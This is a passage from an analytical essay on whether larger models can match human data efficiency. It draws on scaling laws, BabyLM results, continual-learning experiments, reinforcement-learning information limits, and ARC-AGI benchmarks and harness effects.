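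Some of the other assumptions favour Patel. The limit of 7 to 8.5 applies to compute-optimal models, but smaller models are cheaper to run, so companies have good reason to train them for longer. Such a model has a large size penalty and a small data penalty, so increasing its size would save more data. On the re-estimated constants, an infinitely large network could match one with 50 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, using about 88 times less data. This saving is much bigger than Patel allows, but the larger network would still need 450 billion tokens, over 2,000 times a person's total.

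The formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, up to four passes over the same text lower the loss almost as much as the same amount of new text would. If the savings from repetition and size multiplied, a compute-optimal model could train on almost 30 times less data. Some experimental training methods also do better than plain repetition.

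More fundamentally, the exponents describe one kind of network and one way of training it. The limit doesn't depend on A, B or E, so it doesn't restrict how far a better recipe could lower them. Halving B, for instance, would cut the data needed for the same loss by a factor of about 6.7 at any network size. Patel's calculation rules out closing the gap with parameters alone, but not closing it with many ordinary improvements in training. How much of the gap those could close is an open question, and to close all of it they would together have to cut the data needed by a factor of thousands.

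A deeper problem is that the calculation compares networks with the same loss, which people never reach. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, as Gwern (2024) points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. By this measure, a person is a poor learner who stops early. Yet people learn to reason and act well from 200 million tokens while remaining mediocre at predicting text. The formula has no term for these abilities, so it can't be used to calculate how much data a network would need to learn them. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", but loss may also be the wrong measure, in which case a network with a worse loss might be a better learner.

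### Evolution as pretraining

The oldest objection to the comparison is that people don't start from nothing. In Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic, the believer argues that the genome holds a tiny distillation of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which involved far more data than GPT-4 was trained on. At the time, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

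His reply now is that the genome is too small. He gives its size as 3 GB, but it is closer to 0.75 GB, since it has about 3 billion base pairs and each takes two bits to record which of four possibilities it is. Only part of that concerns the brain. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the frontier, takes up 5,000 GB even at one byte per parameter, so evolution can't have handed down anything like a trained network.

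Evolution could still have handed down a good way of training a network. A short program can make an enormous difference to how fast a system learns, and Patel himself suggests that evolution found the right settings and the right goals for learning, such as curiosity. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes a similar view and adds that developers would have to find a substitute for that selection, which would probably take extra computing power. If people learn quickly because evolution gave them a better learning method, then Patel is mostly right about scaling, because training a bigger network by the old method won't supply the better one.

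The objection is stronger when the "pretraining" is childhood. An adult who picks up a new game in minutes already knows that ladders are for climbing and that falling is bad. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), which the same essay describes, people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised the objects so that these assumptions no longer helped, people took over 20 minutes. Many of the most striking contrasts are therefore unfair, because they compare an adult with an untrained network. But Patel's figure of 200 million tokens already includes childhood, so explaining it requires finding either more data in childhood or a better use of that data.

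### What the senses add

The obvious source of more data is what a child sees and feels. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that an optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about ten bits a second, and adds 20% for the second eye, which mostly sees the same things. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before turning 12, this comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits of real information each, has 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child would have 15 times as much data.

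By the same conversion, the child has seen the equivalent of 600 trillion tokens. Patel's own estimate, which includes all the senses, is tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, at least several hundred times less. The two estimates differ in how they treat redundancy. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly identical to what reached it a moment before, and Gwern notes that researchers can usually represent an image with a few hundred or a thousand tokens. The higher estimate accounts for compression within the retina but not for repetition over time, such as a child seeing the same bedroom wall for years.

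Patel and Gwern answer the objection by pointing to people born blind or deaf, who miss a great deal of this data and are as intelligent as anyone else. The researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same reply in the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He thinks over 99% of the brain's sensory input is visual, though he says he hasn't checked the figure. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

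This is good evidence that the quantity of sensory data isn't what makes people intelligent, though it is weaker evidence about how much data they need. One per cent of 600 trillion is still 6 trillion, so on the higher estimate even a blind child would have plenty. But losing 99% of the data would then make almost no difference to the result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn well because they get so much of it.

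Children also choose what to attend to, and in theory a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer. Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children watch the same video hundreds of times. He reports spending weeks of his childhood making Mario jump into the first pit because he liked the noise.

### The size of the brain

The remaining objection applies the scaling law to the brain. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) and that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 15 to 20 times larger than these models. It also learns from far less data than they do, because a lifetime is short.

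According to the re-estimated formula, a network 15 to 20 times larger needs about a quarter as much data. A synapse may well be equivalent to many parameters, but counting it that way doesn't change the result much, since even a network with infinitely many parameters would still need a seventh as much data. Size can therefore explain only a small part of the gap, unless the formula is badly wrong about huge networks trained on little data or the brain trains its network in a different way.

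Byrnes grants that the picture of the brain as a gigantic language model "hangs together" but thinks it is false. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes the gap to many causes, including prior knowledge, size and the ability to practise inside an internal model of the world. It predicts that developers will add the missing pieces by fairly familiar methods, with the need for more computing power as the main drawback. This forecast may be right, but nobody has shown that the pieces together would make models thousands of times more data-efficient.

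### Gwern's conjecture about very large networks

Gwern has proposed a way in which size might matter far more than the formula implies. He starts from grokking. When researchers train a small network on an arithmetic problem, it soon memorises all the examples but gets nearly every new one wrong. If they keep training for long enough, it sometimes begins to get new ones right. The usual explanation is that a training rule steadily shrinks the network's weights. Memorising takes large weights, so the memorised solution slowly becomes harder to maintain, and the network shifts to a simpler one that captures the actual arithmetic.

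Gwern thinks today's language models are stuck at something like the first stage, because they have so much text for so few parameters that they can keep lowering their loss by learning more facts and shortcuts. He suggests instead training a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on a small, varied and carefully chosen dataset. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would call for 2,000 trillion tokens, but he would use far fewer. The weight updates would sometimes be very large, which should throw the network out of each nearby solution before it can settle there (hence "catapulting"). The network would perform badly for most of the training and then, if he is right, reach a solution that generalises as people do.

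He believes the brain works roughly this way, and that this would explain why childhood is so long and why adults remember so little of it. He also compares language models to savants such as Kim Peek, who memorised whole books but couldn't explain many common proverbs. These parallels are suggestive at best, since many theories of the brain could fit them.

Gwern labels the proposal as speculation and rates it "unlikely" to be correct on the scale he uses for his essays. Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, finds the idea attractive but notes that a yearly contest to train good models on about as much data as a child gets has produced no sudden leap in generalisation. He expects Gwern to answer that those models were much too small. This makes the idea expensive to refute. Goedecke estimates that a proper attempt would cost billions of dollars, and the run might look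 like a failure for months before anyone knew whether it was one.

If catapulting did work, Patel's calculation would still be correct for the standard recipe, but the optimists would have a strong case that they were right. Catapulting is still pretraining, with more parameters and a different schedule, so it would count as an improvement to an existing step.

### The route that the limit closes

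If Patel's argument is sound, making networks larger will never let them pretrain on as little data as a person gets, at least under current training methods. That would rule out one route to AGI in the learning sense, but a model could still become a quick learner after pretraining on 40 trillion tokens. Optimists expect this from in-context learning, and Gwern notes that in narrow comparisons networks already seem to learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do. Patel, however, claims that each added skill still takes hundreds of experts, which suggests otherwise. The scaling law describes only the first stage of training, so we can't use it to settle this disagreement.

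The argument has even less bearing on AGI in the performance sense. The same formula that implies a limit to the gains from model size also predicts that more data will keep lowering the loss. A company that can supply 100,000 times as much text as a person reads doesn't need a model that learns from as little data as a person does.

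## Experiments on learning from limited data and after training

Researchers can fix the amount of text and see how good a model they can get from it. This directly tests how far better training methods could close the data gap, which the scaling law can't show.

### A child's worth of words

The best-known tests of learning from limited data come from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023. Its organisers want models that learn from about as many words as a child does. By their count, the language model Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

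Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced the 2026 BabyLM round in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. In its main English tracks, entrants train a model on at most 100 million or 10 million words, depending on the track, and can go over the text at most ten times. The organisers supply a corpus, but entrants may choose their own text. In 2025, over half of the supplied corpus was speech to children and children's stories, and most of the rest was film subtitles and simplified encyclopaedia articles.

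*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the public scores for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. The team's own entry ranked first, averaging 42.25 over nine tests, and the best entry from anyone else averaged 41.80. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 37.38 for the organisers' baseline, a plain GPT-2 network.

Scores differed widely across the tests that make up the average. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compare picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67% to 73% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. They scored 36% to 41% on everyday physical judgements, where guessing would get 37.5%, and 17% to 29% on tracking where objects were after a series of moves. The 2025 version of the tracking test offered five answers, so guessing would have got about 20%.

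Ten million words is a harsh limit, though, because at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a child hears that many in under a year, and one-year-olds couldn't pass these tests either. The 100-million-word track is a fairer comparison with childhood, but models still struggle there with basic facts about the world. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a best score of 59.54 for that track on a test of elementary world knowledge, where guessing would score about 50.

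Most of the methods that work change what the model has to predict. Yang and colleagues rewrote passages compactly to make room for more of them, and later hid the words near a target so that the model had to use information from further back. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one winner in the 2025 round hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. Another was a diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden words. Presenting the text in a planned order, like a school curriculum, was the most popular idea but not among the most effective.

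No entry in the 100-million-word track in 2025 beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which learns to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. When the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the ten-pass limit, its best version scored 63.0 on the language tasks, against 58.4 for the diffusion model.

The contest shows that models can learn a lot of grammar from about as much language as a child encounters. Some 2025 entries roughly matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at picking the grammatical sentence. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from this much data, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. But the 2025 entries scored below people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks, and a workshop paper found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing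 when someone breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

Children also learn by seeing, and the organisers have tried to account for this with a track that combines text and captioned images. No model beat the baselines in that track in 2024, and there was only one entry in 2025. These results are weak evidence about what vision contributes to learning, because captioned photographs are a poor imitation of what a child sees.

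### Learning with unlimited computing power

The ten-pass limit keeps BabyLM affordable, but it doesn't show how much a company with plenty of computing power could extract from the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) removed that limit in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's estimate of how much a person takes in by adulthood, and looked for the best model they could get, however much computing power it took.

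The usual approach is to repeat the text and use a larger network. Past a certain point, this led to overfitting, where a network fits its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues made two changes. First, they used much stronger weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights to discourage memorising. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one, and with it larger networks always did better, at least up to the 1.4 billion parameters they tried. Second, they trained several networks separately on the same text and combined their predictions, which is called ensembling. A passage often contains several clues to what comes next. Ensembling may help partly because each network learns to rely on only some of these clues, and which ones it learns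 depends on its random starting point.

| Method | Best loss on 200 million tokens | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger networks | 3.75 | none (baseline) |
| Adding strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Adding ensembles as well | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two losses are extrapolations to infinitely large networks and, for ensembles, infinitely many of them. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, saved a factor of 3.75. They also trained a single small network on text generated by an ensemble, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit, so most of the improvement is available without running a huge system afterwards.

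These runs also bear on Gwern's conjecture that a huge network trained on little text would eventually make a sudden leap in generalisation. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters per token as Chinchilla, and loss fell smoothly with size. This is slight evidence against the conjecture, but Gwern proposed far larger networks and much more violent updates.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) added machine-written text in a follow-up, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They had an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each document up to 32 times, and trained a new model on the originals and rewrites together. This cut the real data needed by a factor of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the factor to 1.64, and having Llama insert explanations of how each part of a document led to the next raised it to 1.80.

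Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, warn that training on another model's output often leads to model collapse, where models degrade as they learn from each other. Kim and colleagues avoided this in both studies by keeping real text in the training data. A more serious problem is that the 1.80 figure leaves out the some 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that the new model isn't simply copying Llama's knowledge. However, they didn't train their own generator, because models as small as theirs can't reliably follow instructions and experiments with enough data to train a capable one would have been too expensive.

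Rewriting and ensembling work together. If their savings multiplied in full, they would cut the data needed about ninefold, reducing a 50,000-fold gap to over 5,000-fold. Closing the original gap would take six or seven independent improvements as large as the fivefold one. That is conceivable, because researchers gave little attention to data efficiency while text was plentiful, but improvements to the same process often overlap, and nobody has identified all the others that would be needed.

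### How much an attempt can teach

Reinforcement learning is inefficient for a different reason, which is how little information a pass-or-fail reward contains. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time. With a success rate of 1%, the calculation is:

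- Successes are surprising but rare: 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066 bits.
- Failures are common but nearly uninformative: 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.014 bits.
- An attempt therefore yields about 0.08 bits on average.

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, learning whether a 10,000-token attempt succeeded provides about 0.08 bits of information on average. A text of the same length contains about 28,000 bits at Chinchilla's loss of 2.8 bits per token, or roughly 350,000 times as much. Many RL methods also learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing when every attempt fails. At a 1% success rate, this happens in 37% of batches of 100 attempts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that companies buy so many worked examples from experts because RL needs some initial chance of success.

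The comparison with text is misleading in one respect, because most of the bits in a text concern details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, whereas the reward concerns exactly what the developer cares about. A few bits of reward can be enough if the model already has the skill and only needs to use it. Picking the best of 1,000 approaches it already knows takes about ten bits, which it could in principle get from about 120 attempts even at a 1% success rate. Acquiring 10,000 bits of new knowledge from rewards alone would take over 120,000 attempts at the same success rate.

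So the reply works well if RL mostly draws out existing abilities, as Pachocki thinks, but much less well if RL has to add what pretraining lacks.

Developers can get more information from each attempt by choosing tasks that the model passes half the time, which give 12 times as much information per attempt as tasks it passes 1% of the time. They can also score intermediate steps or have another model give detailed feedback. The 2025 BabyLM round included a track for feedback from a teacher model, and its winner used a Llama model to score stories for coherence, readability and creativity. The trained model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, while a plain GPT-2 network trained only on text scored 55.4. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction isn't yet as effective as ordinary pretraining, at least for models this small.

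People also often get only a pass or fail, but they can review a failed attempt and work out where it went wrong. A model can do this too if its prompt includes the failed attempt and the error messages, though it then learns from the prompt without changing its weights.

### Learning within the prompt

Optimists about scaling mainly reply to the complaint that models need too much data by pointing to in-context learning. They argue that a person starting a new job should be compared with a model reading the manual, and that the amount of text the model was trained on beforehand matters no more than how long evolution took to produce humans.

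BabyLM provides some support for this. Its organisers hoped to test entries by putting instructions in the prompt, which would have taken less computation than training each model further on every task. They dropped the plan because robust in-context learning didn't emerge from so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that induction heads formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads are parts of a network that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. In this case at least, more training did produce a new way of learning, as the optimists' argument requires, but it took 12 to 25 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood.

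Training can improve the ability further. Training on the megadocs that Kim and colleagues built lowered loss most on long scientific papers, where a good prediction may depend on something many pages earlier.

In-context learning has become far stronger in frontier models, although the available measurements aren't directly comparable. GPT-5 failed the card-sorting test in 2025, while Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games a year later. It is now hard to argue that frontier models can't learn anything new after training, whatever these scores imply about general intelligence.

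The harder limits are how much the prompt can hold and how long the model keeps what it learns. Some models accept about a million tokens in a prompt. If an office worker takes in 2,000 words an hour, that is about 21,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the prompt could hold around nine working weeks of it. But a model also fills the prompt with its own reasoning, failed attempts and tool output, and can use up weeks' worth of space on a single difficult task. It may also overlook information that is in the prompt. When the session ends, the model loses everything it learned unless someone has saved it.

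### Why training erases old skills

The obvious way to make learning permanent is to keep adjusting the model's weights, but this tends to damage skills the model already has. The problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and a network with two weights is enough to show why it happens.

Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 do this correctly. The new task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new task raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because the second input is always zero. The network now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. It forgot the old task, even though the weights 3 and −1 would have solved both, because the new examples contained no information about the old task.

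The standard remedy is to mix in examples of the old task, which would have led the network to the better solution. Developers can also penalise changes to the model's old behaviour, or freeze the original weights and add new ones. These methods partly work, but each makes learning slower or more expensive, or restricts what the model can learn.

Yang and colleagues tested a version of the second remedy in 2026. They trained their 10-million-word model further to use information from earlier in a passage and to keep its existing predictions on ordinary inputs. In both runs, it did better across the nine tests than the same model after ordinary further training. The gain over the original model was small, from 42.02 to 42.25.

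In their other experiments, a model sometimes recovered its performance on familiar examples of an old task but could no longer apply the skill to new ones. Testing an updated model only on familiar questions would miss this forgetting.

In 2025, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment closer to what companies do. They took Meta's pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A combination of eight networks trained this way averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 24.3% for the original model. The combination scored slightly higher than a single network trained with standard settings on 73 billion tokens, so Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold saving in data.

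About half of the improvement over the standard settings came from smaller batches and repeated text, so the impressive figure partly reflects how poorly those settings suited the job. The model also used four billion tokens on a single subject, about 20 times what a person takes in by adulthood, and still got only 53% on a set of primary-school word problems. All three tests were mathematical, so they can't show what the model forgot.

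### Substitutes for continual learning

Companies mostly work around the problem. They use long prompts for jobs that last days or weeks. For longer jobs, the software running the model can have it write notes and read them later. Notes suit anything that people can easily put into words, such as a client's preferences or the tax office's ruling on an unclear form, but they are a poor substitute for practice. An accountant who has seen thousands of tax returns can often tell that something is off before she can explain why, and reading her notes wouldn't give a newcomer the same ability.

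Frequent retraining could supply that kind of skill. Every few months, a company can gather new material from all its users and mix it with the old training data to limit forgetting. Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a company can afford to do this extremely inefficiently because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Retraining is weaker for work that only a few people do, since one firm's unusual procedures may produce too few examples to teach the model anything, and the firm may not want to share them.

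Belova and colleagues propose a more radical workaround, which uses many small models that each specialise in one field and another model that sends questions to the right ones. A company could then update the tax model without risk to the medical one. The researchers expect such a collection to approach the breadth of AGI and make a single general model unnecessary. But someone would still have to build each specialist model and set out its field's concepts and rules explicitly, so the collection would be weakest on problems that don't belong to any established field.

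Together, these substitutes may be enough to produce something practically close to AGI. The system would not be AGI in the learning sense, because it would still need large amounts of data to learn any lasting skill it couldn't write down.

### From small models to large ones

The main advantage of small experiments is that they separate the effect of a better method from the effect of more data. Developers of frontier models usually change both at once, so outsiders can't tell which caused an improvement. Kim and colleagues kept the training text fixed and still got much better models, which is solid evidence that standard pretraining wastes data.

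It is less certain whether the savings would hold for frontier models. Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict about the same proportional saving at any scale. But a training set of 40 trillion tokens is 25,000 times larger than the largest they tested. Even if the savings did hold, companies would have little reason to pay for them while they can still buy or generate more data. That may change, since Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by only 3%.

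A failure at small scale is harder to interpret than a success. Someone who had studied only BabyLM models would have concluded that language models can't learn robustly from their prompts, but larger models can. Lasting learning might also appear only at larger scale, so the poor results of small models don't rule it out in very large ones. But this possibility isn't evidence for the optimists' view until a large model shows the ability.

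## Tests on unfamiliar problems

Frontier models can learn from their prompts in a way that small ones can't, but researchers disagree about how well the larger models handle problems unlike those in their training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

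Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations on them. A model trained this way can apply all the standard techniques, but there is little reason to expect it to show good judgement in other kinds of programming.

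Sutskever also suspects that companies often unintentionally design RL tasks around public tests, because they want good scores when they release a model. That could explain why models in 2025 passed hard exams but might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

He accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see, move and perhaps drive so quickly. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he thinks people must have a better way of learning. Teachers have spent centuries adapting mathematics courses to human learners, but that probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because models train on the same textbooks.

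Sutskever gave examples rather than measurements. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he clarified soon afterwards that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing. The two students in his example get similar results in programming competitions, so a measurement that tells them apart would have to test them on something neither has practised.

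### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 as a test of this kind. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, but a miniature one might look like this, where each number is a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

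```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
1 0 0    1 0 0     0 0 0    0 2 0     0 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 1 0 0     0 0 0 -> 0 2 0     0 0 3 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    1 0 0     0 2 0    0 2 0     0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

Filling the coloured cell's whole column fits both examples, so the answer is a right-hand column of 3s. Drawing a line down from the coloured cell fits only the first example, because in the second the cell is already at the bottom. Every real task has its own rule, and solving it takes only ideas that people acquire very early in life, such as objects and basic geometry.

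Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and holds yearly competitions. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks have the same format but combine several rules or steps. The foundation tried the tasks on over 400 untrained people to make sure every task was solvable. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

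Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations, and pretraining models on more text helped little. Scores rose in 2024, when competition entrants reached 53.5% by training a network a little further on each task's own examples, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made large gains by reasoning at length. In March 2026, the newest models still did badly if they answered without reasoning first.

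Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The best frontier models scored 3.0% in May 2025. That year's competition winner, a small network trained partly on artificial tasks, reached 24%. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

This is strong evidence against the narrow view that pretraining alone would be enough. It fits the broader view of scaling much better, because the gains came with reasoning time and reinforcement learning.

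### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

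Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt. Many of the games were solved by six or more people. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means some people can solve each game, but a typical person may well fail at several.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each level, the foundation uses the median number of moves among the people who finished as the human baseline, h. A model that finishes in m moves scores (h/m)² for the level, with a cap slightly above the human score. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline gives a score of 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

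Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark was released, scored 0.50%. A score this low can still reflect some success, since a model that finished only the first level of every game, using five times as many moves as a human, would score 0.27%. Squaring also makes progress look more abrupt, because a model that halves its moves quadruples its score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models scored lower than Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

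In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation expected that counting moves would provide the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. It also thought that models might need far more exploration than people even when they won. GPT-6 Astra proved that guess wrong in September. With OpenAI's memory features turned on, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The result is more impressive because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level.

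Moves are only one measure of efficiency, however. Astra had no time limit between moves, and its run cost over $300 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. That bonus didn't depend on how many moves they used, so they had little reason to think hard before pressing a key to see what it did. Still, Astra had to work out each game's rules from very few observations, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

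### Two harnesses

Astra's two harnesses differ in what they carry over between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible reply and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning. It also summarises older material when the prompt gets too long, which is called compaction.

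OpenAI had complained about the standard version in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it showed that keeping the reasoning and using compaction made an enormous difference. In one game where no frontier model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six. ARC Prize replied, The Decoder reports, that standard conditions keep comparisons between companies fair. It now publishes both kinds of result. For Astra, they were:

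| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

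ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. This is reasonable, since a person can hand a job over to a colleague by writing a good summary. But the human players kept their memories from move to move, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people.

Whether a harness contains knowledge of the games matters more for generality. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A harness like this contains some of its designers' intelligence, and its benefits don't carry over reliably. Keeping a model's reasoning is different because it would help with almost any long task. It counts as a gradual improvement to an existing method by the rule set out earlier.

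Better memory may also explain some of the apparent leap in intelligence. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims to have reached 99.95% with Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. If that result holds for the private games, a model from July could already do most of what was widely reported in September.

Early scores may also have been low because models struggled to perceive the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. A model may receive 4,096 numbers where a person sees shapes on a screen. The foundation disagrees, because the Duke harness let a model win without any change in how it received the grid. That result shows that a model can read the grid when given the right strategy, but not that it can make sense of an unfamiliar game from scratch.

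### Familiar problems with changes

Researchers can also make a problem less familiar by altering one that models know well. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in a popular set of school mathematics problems, and most models' scores fell somewhat. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of those picked on Sunday are smaller than average. Some models subtracted these five from the total. On problems with such remarks, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview fell by about 17 percentage points, and the worst-affected model's fell by about 65.

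Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), tested models on puzzles that could be made harder without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks. Models had to write out their moves, and a simulator checked them.

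Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on easy versions of the puzzles. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. Past a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed completely, and reasoning models started to reason less as they approached that point, although they were well within their output limits. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. One model could get about 100 moves right in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five in a river crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The researchers suggested that it had seen few river crossings of that size in training.

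Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that flaws in the tests caused some of the failures. River crossings with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, but the models got a zero for failing to find one. Large Hanoi puzzles also need more output than the models could produce. At ten tokens a move, 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, about five times the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one.

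This explains the river crossings well but only part of the Hanoi result. Solving ten disks would take about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests and found that models easily solved very large river crossings when a solution existed, but still struggled with Hanoi at around eight disks. Careless errors could explain this. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would complete the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time, even if it understood the method perfectly. Such errors would also explain why providing the algorithm didn't help.

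The models in all these studies are several generations old, and the closest evidence about current ones comes from ARC-AGI-3. Astra finished nearly every game by keeping compact notes on where objects were, how they behaved and what to do next. When ARC Prize also let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrols, then checked its predictions against the game. Lawsen had argued that models should get credit for solving puzzles by writing code. The results show that Astra can form and carry out a plan in an unfamiliar setting. They can't show that careless errors have disappeared, because the games need far fewer moves than a ten-disk tower.

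### Whether practice in one subject helps with others

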